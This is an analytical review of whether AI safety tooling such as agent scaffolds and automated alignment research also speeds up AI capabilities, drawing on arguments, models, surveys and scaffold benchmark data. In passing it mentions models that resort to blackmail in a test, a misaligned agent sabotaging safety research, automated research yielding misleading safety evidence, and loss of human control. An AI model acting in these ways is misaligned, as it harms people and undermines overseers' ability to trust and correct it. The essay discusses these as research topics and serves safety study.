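Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give similar advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, without relying on the argument about serial time. They focus on general capability, which includes a model's accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. Improving it can make a model safer, because the model makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous, because it can do greater damage. A knowledgeable, quick-witted agent is not necessarily honest or kind, so researchers who raise a safety score by making a model more intelligent may not have made anyone safer.

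Suppose a researcher can change a model in one of two ways. The first raises its score on a safety measure without otherwise making it more capable, while the second raises both safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard only the first as a clear gain. They want safety researchers at least to improve the balance between safety and capability, and preferably to avoid raising general capability at all. Some safety measures improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety research should produce gains beyond those. They also want researchers to measure their work's effects on both safety and capability.

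Following the rule often means choosing some parts of a safety goal over others. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika would have safety researchers work on calibration and honesty. They also worry that training models on users' preferences would advance general capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest instead teaching models about lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship.

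Some researchers object that they need more capable models before they can study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can already work on plenty of important and neglected problems, and can let others advance capability and then study the results. This answer has become stronger for research on agents, because anyone can now rent a capable commercial agent and study it without building a better scaffold.

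They are also unconvinced that an organisation with good motives should race to build powerful AI first. They doubt that it could reliably keep a large lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety. They also address the fear that safety work will create false confidence and lead companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort in the first place, though the field should watch for this problem later.

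### What the rule excludes

Christiano thought a strict version of the rule would rule out too much practical work. In a later exchange with Hendrycks, he pointed out that companies hesitate to use AI because it is unreliable and confidently makes false statements. Research that fixes either problem makes AI more valuable. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability than one unit of safety with none, if the units took similar amounts of labour.

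Hendrycks replied that commercial value and general capability are different. For example, most research on defending models against deliberately misleading inputs had not made models more accurate on ordinary inputs. But his broad list of general capabilities included planning, carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness and access to the internet. Almost any improvement to a coding agent's scaffold would raise at least one of these.

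They also disagreed about the size of the harm. Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. In another discussion he put the harm at 1–10% of the value of the safety work, then closer to 1% after allowing for other causes of AI progress, such as better chips. He guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety research by 30%, partly because the remaining topics would become crowded. If these guesses are even roughly right, a strict rule does far more harm than it prevents.

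They are averages, however, and one influential idea can have more effect than thousands of ordinary projects. Hendrycks believed that alignment researchers' work on human feedback had already made ChatGPT arrive much sooner and drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano thought how OpenAI released ChatGPT was more to blame than the research.

Christiano and Hendrycks both opposed building more capable systems just to study their dangers sooner. A scaffold designed to set a new record on coding tasks is hard to defend on either view. They disagree about capability gains that are a by-product of safety work. Christiano would probably welcome a monitor that catches an agent's mistakes even if it also made the agent more useful, whereas Hendrycks would want to know whether it improved the agent's general performance.

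### Researchers who judge their own projects

Hendrycks accepted that, in principle, research should be judged by its balance between safety and capability. But he thought this was a poor guide for everyday decisions, because researchers face uncertainty, competition and strong incentives to convince themselves that their own work helps safety on balance. A norm of avoiding side effects on capability leaves less room for excuses, especially if a large field has to apply it.

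One reader of Soares's argument observed that most of a project's possible benefits to alignment haven't happened yet, so a researcher can reach almost any conclusion about its net effect. People will tend to conclude that the work they are already doing is good.

In a related argument from 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, said that capability work brings investment, publications and prestige, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. They therefore wanted much stronger evidence before anyone deliberately advanced capability for the sake of safety. They added that even honest mistakes are more harmful because a single group can go ahead without consulting the others. If ten groups assess the same risky idea and nine reject it, the most optimistic group can still build it.

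A safety researcher at DeepMind had not seen these incentives in the two alignment groups they had experience with. The researcher thought people worried about AI risk had put far more effort into arguing for caution, and wanted Conjecture's staff to argue that the harm was large instead of just demanding a higher standard of proof.

Critics of dual-use work can be biased too. Soares exempted theoretical research on agents, a field in which MIRI had worked for years. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated their rule with anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs), on which both had published. They may still be right, but this suggests that a funder should give little weight to an applicant's own estimate of the balance and more to an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer.

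### Whether slower capability progress helps safety research

Soares's argument assumes that safety research benefits from more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they make less safety progress at every level of capability. This assumes that safety research doesn't speed up to match. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make such a speed-up harder, because competition draws people and AI labour away from safety.

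The opposing view is that results from weak systems may not apply to powerful ones, and that powerful systems can do alignment research, so slowing AI down might slow alignment too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith agrees that automated research would help greatly but points out that the AIs doing it would also need time. He also worries that restraint could build up overhangs and that enforcing it internationally could concentrate power.

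*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models these effects mathematically. In the model, one laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and within 18 months its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At full speed, the probability that people lose control of AI is 75%. None of these numbers is estimated from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the division of computing power is Gan's own assumption.

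The hazard, or risk of catastrophe per month, is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger of having AI at its current level, k is the danger of each further unit of capability, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower progress increases exposure to h, because more months are spent at each level, but it also gives S more time to grow before the next level arrives. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving computing power to it from capability research would make a catastrophe more likely.

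In the main version of the model, half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of that power. A regulator can get computing power for more safety research by taking it from customers, which causes no delay, or from capability research, which does. The regulator must also limit the total loss of services to customers.

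If customers may lose at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, a constant transfer from them to safety research raises safety's share to 14.8% and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Concentrating the extra safety research near the start cuts the probability to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the best policies Gan found when the shares could change over time.

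| Limit on lost services | Only customers give up computing power | Research may slow; customers can use all the freed computing power afterwards | Research may slow; customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the smallest limit, slowing capability research adds less than one percentage point of safety. The main version assumes that computing power can produce a good deal of safety knowledge, so this result counts less against Soares than it seems to. Gan also tries a version closer to serial research, in which nine tenths of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power. In that version, slowing capability research is the more efficient way to gain safety, whatever customers can do with the freed computing power.

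The answer also depends on how much of its computing power a laboratory already spends on research. Slowing research is the cheaper option if that share is more than about 64%. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and some safety work.

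The most relevant result for agent tooling concerns safety research that also advances capability. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works, and has the regulator choose fixed shares before knowing which is true. With the 11.5% limit, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability. Where it does, not knowing can add 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed computing power. Finding out in advance whether safety research advances capability would remove that worst-case increase, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

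The loss arises because the regulator misses an opportunity to have more safety research done. A regulator who knew about the spillover could choose more of it, because the spillover makes up for some of the delay and gives customers better service. Soares would probably disagree that this is so benign. The main model has a single laboratory and assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches its final level. If the danger continues after that, the probability of catastrophe under the regulator's fixed policy is 99%.

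## The case for choosing tools by who gains from them

Soares and Hendrycks worried about how much a safety project speeds up AI in general. Forethought expects AI to advance quickly whatever safety researchers do, and asks which uses of it should come first. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) call this approach "differential AI development", which is differential technological development applied to AI. It includes encouraging safer ways of building AI, such as the scaffolded agents Christiano preferred, but they focus mainly on applications.

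Proponents favour applications that help people foresee problems, agree on a response and carry it out. A forecasting system could warn a government about a dangerous technology before it arrives, and an automated negotiator could find terms on which rival laboratories would stop racing. Automated alignment research could make a problem that nobody can solve in time solvable with enough computing power. But Forethought warns that better coordination tools might help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments might set off a race to extort others with credible threats.

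### How to bring an application forward

Suppose a charity wants AI that helps officials avoid large mistakes. On Forethought's advice, it could collect records of past errors for a model to learn from and write a graded test of the model's advice. It could also build a scaffold, which the next model may make obsolete but which could still be worthwhile if it adds ability at a critical time. If the model is already good enough but officials don't use it, a clearer interface, a trusted brand or better privacy protection would help more than further work on the AI.

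As AI takes over more research, progress in a field will also depend increasingly on how much computing power the field is given. Forethought therefore wants to persuade companies and governments early to reserve some for the applications that reduce risk. It also wants researchers to save working notes and conversations, from which a future model could learn how they reach their results.

A single group can do most of the work of speeding up a helpful application without anyone's permission. Slowing down a harmful one is harder, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out, because if one investor is talked out of a project, another may take their place. In March 2025 Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on threats to human survival should make helpful applications a focus.

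Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider whether their plan would speed up AI overall. A negotiation tool would probably have little effect, because it contributes almost nothing to core AI research. It might attract investment to AI through hype, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. They are less sure about automated research, because methods that automate one field may help automate another. For such tools, they would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

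Agent tooling mostly belongs to this less certain group. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* identifies the ability to do AI research and engineering as the most worrying capability, because automating that work could make progress extremely fast. The note proposes that only an international project should train very large models aimed at this ability, while governments use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to encourage forecasting, policy advice and other forms of "artificial wisdom". A better general coding agent is closer to what the proposal would restrict than to what it would subsidise.

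### What companies will build anyway

One reader of Forethought's proposal thought that about 5% of the field should focus on it, not 30%. The reader argued that businesses will build most forecasting and negotiation tools by default, because politicians, business leaders and academics all want better predictions, and companies would pay for tools that help them negotiate mergers. Businesses have less reason to automate research on AI safety, governance and strategy, so the reader saw most of the opportunity there. The reader expected safety researchers to contribute mainly training data, such as early drafts paired with finished reports, and judgements of how good an AI's research is. Other people could design the interfaces.

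One of Forethought's authors replied that a tool can be worth speeding up even if the market would supply it a little later. Forecasting and negotiation tools are unlikely to be the most profitable products companies could build. The same argument could also be used to dismiss automated safety research, since whoever leads the race to build powerful AI has an obvious interest in making it safe.

A company has a commercial reason to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, but less reason to study failures that would appear only in much more powerful systems, especially if a competitor might release first. Tools for studying those failures are probably the most neglected. General trace viewers and coding scaffolds are the least neglected, because the companies that sell agents need them for their own work.

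### Whether a tool can help safety alone

If a tool makes every AI advance arrive six months earlier, safety researchers could get the same help by waiting six months. The tool is useful to them only if it changes the order in which advances arrive. Some researchers therefore want to improve the AI abilities that safety research particularly needs, such as philosophical reasoning and judgement on questions without a clear right answer.

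A critic of this plan argued in 2026 that capability research lacks the same abilities. An AI that reasons well about unclear questions could suggest new model designs as well as new approaches to alignment. Techniques can also spread, as when asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, led, according to the critic, to the reasoning models that companies now sell.

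A researcher who works on such improvements replied that new data improves a model's other skills less than new techniques do. If philosophers record their discussions and a company trains a model on them, the model may get better at philosophy without getting much better at engineering. Capability researchers had told this researcher that training on one type of task usually doesn't carry over very far to others, at least at small scale. Companies are also trying so hard to automate AI research already that a philosophy dataset would add little.

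For agent tooling, this suggests that a collection of graded alignment problems is a safer contribution than a new general method for making agents plan. But the collection could also advance capability, because a company that finds training on it works unusually well can collect similar problems in other fields.

### A forecast of which research speeds up first

Even a tool that everyone can use might favour safety if safety researchers get more out of it. But a forecaster predicted in early 2026 that most areas of capability research would become ten times faster before safety research did. The forecaster compared five areas of safety research with five of capability research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make automation easier. The ratings combined the forecaster's judgement with that of three chatbots.

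The table gives each group's average ratings. The final scores are weighted averages of the ratings, and the last column shows how much each factor adds to capability research's lead in those scores.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
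| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Capability research scores 6.45 overall and safety research 5.21. The forecaster attributed the gap mainly to capability research having clearer feedback and relying more on engineering. An agent trying to make training cheaper can measure the cost after each attempt, but one trying to make a model honest may have no reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. A misaligned agent might also sabotage the attempt to make a model honest.

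Safety research's one large advantage is that it needs less computing power. A capability team may have to wait for chips however many agents it uses, while a safety team can often use extra labour immediately. This advantage almost cancels the effect of feedback. If the forecaster had given computing power a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5, the two groups would have tied. One reader thought that capability tasks take longer than the forecast assumed, but this matters less, because even the lowest possible rating for short tasks would only reduce capability research's lead from 1.24 to about 0.7.

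The scores for safety and capability research also overlap, which the averages don't show. Tests of dangerous capabilities score 5.93 and work on controlling untrusted AI scores 5.78, both higher than research on new training algorithms at 5.37. Alignment theory has the lowest score of the ten areas, 4.04, and agent scaffolding has the highest, 7.35, so agents may be especially good at improving agents.

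The forecaster spent about a week on this and called the model highly uncertain. The scores also have no fixed relation to time, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean two months or five years, and a two-month lead would matter much less. Still, the reasons are plausible, so the burden of proof is on anyone who says that a general tool will help safety researchers more.

The forecaster's main remedy was to give safety research better feedback. Researchers could train models with known faults for agents to find, or build simulated settings in which one team tries to get past another's safeguards. Companies could also let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capability researchers get it. The forecaster was most enthusiastic about building tools to automate safety research, despite "a significant risk" that they would speed up capability research too.

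Anthropic's experiments show that agents can already do useful safety research when they get feedback in the form of a score. In April, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they were already helping to develop new models. In August, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had found ways to reduce ten common alignment failures, as measured by benchmarks, without making the model less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

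The score may be wrong, however. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading evidence that a system is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. A safety team that gets such evidence sooner is worse off, but a simple measure of research speed would count the faster result as a gain.

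### One researcher's estimate, before and after

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives a rare estimate from inside a safety project. The researcher was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split the numbers inside a neural network into parts that people can understand, and guessed that 6 to 12 months of improving tools and scaffolds, without improving the models themselves, could make this work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

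The team spent most of its time in a cycle of training many small versions of a model with different settings, studying the results, and then either trying more settings or changing the training objective. The researcher imagined a large group of agents each going through this cycle a few times, while people reviewed the most promising results and chose what to try next. The agents would not need good high-level ideas, because most of the savings would come from routine experiments.

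Two months later the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three hours. The measurements were also harder to interpret, and people had to think more carefully about which experiments to run. The researcher still thought the earlier figure had been right for the earlier work.

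A short calculation shows why the change made such a difference. If tools reduce a fraction p of the work to almost no time and leave the rest alone, the project becomes

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. A threefold speed-up needs p to be at least two thirds, and a fivefold one needs 80%. If only a third to a half of the work is suitable for agents, even perfect tools give a speed-up of 1.5 to 2. The limit comes from the part of the work that the tools don't reach, so a better scaffold can't remove it.

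Another researcher doubted the larger figure for a different reason. They agreed that people waste a lot of time on tedious tasks, but thought the tasks were hard to delegate to agents. They expected to gain more by building better experimental software themselves.

Neither figure shows that safety gains more than capability, because the same agents could run capability experiments, often with clearer measurements.

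### Help with theory

Yudhister Kumar argued in May 2026 that AI's help with theory favours safety. Kumar expected AI to be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and thought it was improving faster at mathematics than at automated AI research. If so, people's ability to prove things about AI systems would, for a time, grow faster than AI's ability to improve itself. Proofs would be particularly valuable if alignment was hard, because trial and error might not be enough.

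In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that capability research would benefit less because developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas a safety method for a dangerous system has to work every time. Another noted that, with a few exceptions, theory had contributed little to the progress of deep learning over the previous twenty years. A third was less reassured, because a full theory of how neural networks learn might also show developers how to train them faster.

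The mathematical part of Kumar's forecast has held up well, but safety problems are still hard to state precisely. One critic said there were basically no precisely stated mathematical problems whose solutions would help much. Kumar agreed that some questions were far from being stated precisely, but thought others were closer, such as how to divide a neural network into circuits that each do one job. If proofs were easy to produce, researchers could also test a definition quickly by working out what follows from it.

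Alignment theory came last in the early-2026 forecast, largely because its feedback was rated 1.4 out of 10. As a rough estimate, if proof-checking raised that rating to 9 and nothing else changed, alignment theory's total would rise from 4.04 to about 6.3, almost level with the average for capability research. Only the precisely stated part of the field would benefit, though. Kumar therefore wanted tools that help people turn vague safety concerns into exact specifications, and said almost nobody was building them on a scale that could use $100 million of computing power. Such tools are more likely to favour safety than another general coding agent, because capability researchers need them less.

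### Whether safety research has needed stronger models

Defenders of capability research often say that safety research depends on it. In 2026, a researcher tested this claim on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much the main result of each depended on frontier models, the most capable available at the time. It found enough evidence to score 477 of them.

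| Score | Meaning | Example | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models | Definitions and proofs about reward hacking | 59 (12.4%) |
| 2 | Weaker models were enough | A training method that makes models more robust, shown on Llama 2 | 248 (52.0%) |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | Models that resort to blackmail in a test | 157 (32.9%) |
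| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules | 13 (2.7%) |

64.4% of the contributions neither needed frontier models nor gained much from stronger ones. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, while 62.5% of those on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share that needed frontier models, 8.9%, probably because a weak model is a poor test of a safeguard.

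The finding that few contributions needed frontier models seems fairly robust. Even when the researcher reworded the instructions to favour high scores, only 5 of 100 sampled contributions scored 4. The distinction between scores of 2 and 3 is less reliable. The researcher scored ten contributions by hand and agreed with the language model on five. All the disagreements were between a 2 and a 3.

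These results cannot show what would happen if capability progress were faster or slower. Researchers choose topics that suit the models they have, and the data leave out papers that would have required a stronger model, as well as unpublished work inside the leading laboratories. Among the most cited contributions, 47.9% scored 3 and 7.3% scored 4, but this doesn't mean that stronger models made them influential, because leading laboratories have better models and also attract more attention.

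The weaker models also came from earlier capability research. The share of contributions that scored 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, after capable chat models became available, and then stayed about the same. This fits the view that safety researchers benefited from one large advance and have not yet done all the work it made possible. If so, they still have plenty to do without further capability advances.

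The study bears only indirectly on agent tools, because it scored what a result depended on, not how long the work took. A mathematical proof would probably score 1 even if an AI had checked every step and saved the mathematician a month.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

Evidence from other sciences suggests that faster work on individual tasks doesn't lead directly to faster discovery. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. But Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who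 saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These are scientists' own estimates, and the survey's online panels may have included too many frequent AI users.

AI research has an advantage over biology here, because most of its experiments run on computers. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can go from idea to test entirely on computers, although they still need computing power and good benchmarks. This applies to both safety and capability research, but they would probably run short of different things. If agents tripled the number of ideas in each, capability researchers would wait for chips, while safety researchers would more often wait for someone who could judge whether the results meant anything, and that judgement is harder to buy than chips.

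AI also seems to influence what scientists choose to study. Nearly half of those surveyed said AI encouraged less risky, more incremental projects in their own work. AI safety researchers would be doing the same if they spent more time on failures that already have a benchmark and less on failures nobody knows how to measure. A tool that makes results easier to check would help reduce the backlog of unchecked results, but one that only produces more experiments could add to it.

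### How to measure who gains more

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it was unclear whether AI raised productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams. They want companies to compare the two by testing AI on research tasks, surveying staff and running randomised trials. Surveys are cheap, but people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported figures on its contributors' productivity. To show whether AI helps safety research more than capability research, such figures would have to be reported separately for each.

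A randomised trial could settle whether a particular tool helps safety research more than capability research. A laboratory would list the projects that its safety and capability teams were about to start, and give the tool to a random half of each team's projects. The other projects would keep the agents they already use. The laboratory would then measure how long each project took to produce a result that independent reviewers accepted, without telling the reviewers which projects had used the tool. Some months later, the reviewers would check the results again for errors they had missed.

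The laboratory should time whole projects. Suppose a tool halves the time that both teams spend writing code, and that code takes up 60% of a capability project but only 30% of a safety project. A trial of coding tasks would show equal gains. But the capability project would finish in 70% of its former time and the safety project in 85%, so capability research would become 1.43 times as fast and safety research only 1.18 times. If the capability project then had to wait for chips, safety research could gain more. The laboratory should also record how people use the time they save because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people could spend time meant for oversight on advancing capability instead.

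The trial should also include safety researchers outside the large companies. Capability teams often already have good internal tools, so a public tool may add little to their work. A small nonprofit without its own engineers could gain much more, and a trial inside one laboratory would miss that difference.

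## How much capability a tool adds that would not have come anyway

A randomised trial can show how much a tool helps the people who receive it today, but not how long they would otherwise have waited for something similar. The capability a project adds depends on both how much the tool raises performance with the model held fixed and how much sooner that gain arrives because of the project.

### What a scaffold was worth in 2023 and 2024

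Early scaffolds could add a lot of capability. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model fixed 11.0% of the bugs with an ordinary Linux command line and one worked demonstration. It fixed 18.0% with the demonstration and added commands designed for a language model: a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search command that returned at most 50 results, and an editor that rejected changes containing certain errors.

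Yang and colleagues also give a larger gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares the full system with a command line that lacked the demonstration. The new interface added 7 points when both systems had the demonstration and 9 when neither did. Small design choices mattered too. When the search command showed its results one at a time, as editors for people often do, the model tended to look through every match and fixed only 12.0% of the bugs, compared with 15.7% when it had no search command.

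Percentage points on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well with a tool as a model trained with a larger amount C′ performs without it, the gain is

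C′ / C.

For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, did better on some tests than GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and adapting a model to use one typically cost less than 1% of its original training. They listed three kinds of scaffold but had enough data to estimate the gain from only one, an agent. Its gain was above 10 on a test of short programming problems, and it cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. A gain of 10 on one test also doesn't make a model ten times as good in general, because extra training improves many skills and a tool may improve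 only one.

### Whether the gain has shrunk

In 2025, scaffolds built for one kind of task still usually did better than general-purpose ones. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared the two types running the same models. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on bug-fixing and in 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of published research. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

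*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no clear advantage for commercial scaffolds. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a very simple loop, then resampled the data many times. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Quadrupling the number of tokens (pieces of text) that Opus 4.5 could use in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

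Some of this disagreement may be noise, since an agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks in the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) used such reruns as a baseline in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

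In Liu and Han's comparison, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. With an older model, Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code scored within one task of the current release. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the choice of tool. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

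*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 642 tasks and found similar results for two of them. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones. The benchmarks differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Source | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0% | 18.0% | 7.0 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 |
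| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 9.2 |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |

The gaps are small partly because the tests are easy. A model that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five points from any scaffold. The 45 hard tasks are better evidence because Opus 5.5 still fails about a fifth of them, and no scaffold gives it a clear lead there either.

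The same model can still score very differently depending on the scaffold it runs in. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher on one benchmark in Codex than in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built specifically for reproducing research. On a corrected version of that benchmark, however, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026) finds gaps of 20 points or more for Opus 4.6 on a public leaderboard of command-line tasks, but different teams submit those entries and may let the model think for different lengths of time.

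Such gaps show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a model's score. For example, OpenCode's 9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come mostly from answers that hit a length limit, after which OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. But a funder needs to know how much a new scaffold improves on the best one already available. For the strongest models on well-specified coding tasks, that improvement now looks small. It may still be large for weaker models, or in fields where nobody has built a decent scaffold.

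This probably changed because developers now train models to do what scaffolds once did. GPT-4 Turbo needed special commands to navigate a project, whereas Opus 5.5 needs only a command line. Ho and Denain expect the same to happen to set-ups that use elaborate prompts to coordinate several agents, as they write in *AI software progress*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

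Scaffolds still affect how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, another scaffold that Dan and colleagues tested. Pi's score was 1.5 points lower, but a laboratory with a fixed budget could solve nearly twice as many tasks with it. If the laboratory uses agents for research, Pi could therefore speed up capability progress despite its lower score.

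Benchmarks also miss how people work with agents. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's agents worked alone, while people usually check on these products as they go. A convenient interface can lead many more people to give work to an agent without improving its test scores.

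### How much sooner the gain arrives

If a scaffold raises a score by 10 points and somebody else would have released an equally good one three months later, the project gives the world 10 extra points for three months, or 30 point-months. After that, the world is roughly where it would have been anyway. If the other scaffold would have come a week later, the project adds about 2.3 point-months, even though a test on the day of release gives the same result in both cases.

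The early gain matters for safety to the extent that it makes later AI arrive sooner. If the scaffold makes AI research 2% faster (another invented number) while it is ahead, a three-month lead advances the field by a little under two days, and a one-week lead by about three and a half hours.

Nobody knows the lead in advance, and the most likely value can be a poor guide. If there is an 80% chance that a rival would have appeared within a week and a 20% chance that it would have taken three months, the expected lead is

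0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 91 ≈ 24 days.

Most of the average effect comes from the less likely case, in which others would have taken much longer to build the tool. An applicant who says that others would "probably" have built it within days may be right and still underestimate that average.

Christiano's examples of independent invention suggest that leads are usually short. Users repeatedly discovered, for instance, that GPT-3 did better when it reasoned in writing. Methods for agents also appeared close together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces modern agents to three papers from 2023: Toolformer, which taught a model when to use tools; ReAct, which alternated reasoning with actions; and Reflexion, which had an agent write criticisms of its failed attempts. The three papers addressed neighbouring parts of the same problem, so if one had not appeared, another team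 might well have filled the gap.

However, similar designs are weaker evidence than they seem that a paper hastened a product. METR describes Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct. ReAct may have hastened Codex by months if OpenAI's engineers got the idea from it, but hastened it very little if they would have written that loop anyway. Codex would look much the same in both cases. People who disagree about whether research on RLHF (training a model towards outputs that people rate highly) hastened ChatGPT face the same problem.

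A better reason to expect a short lead is that businesses now spend billions on coding agents, and scaffolds are cheap to develop. Popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. A team working at that pace could copy a useful open-source feature within days.

A project adds less capability if rivals would soon have invented the feature themselves, but more if they can copy it quickly. If rivals would have invented it next week, publishing it today changes little. If none of them would have thought of it for a year, fast copying gives the gain to every company at once, and the project adds much more capability than one would estimate from its own users. A funder should therefore ask how soon others would have had the idea, and not be reassured that they can copy it quickly.

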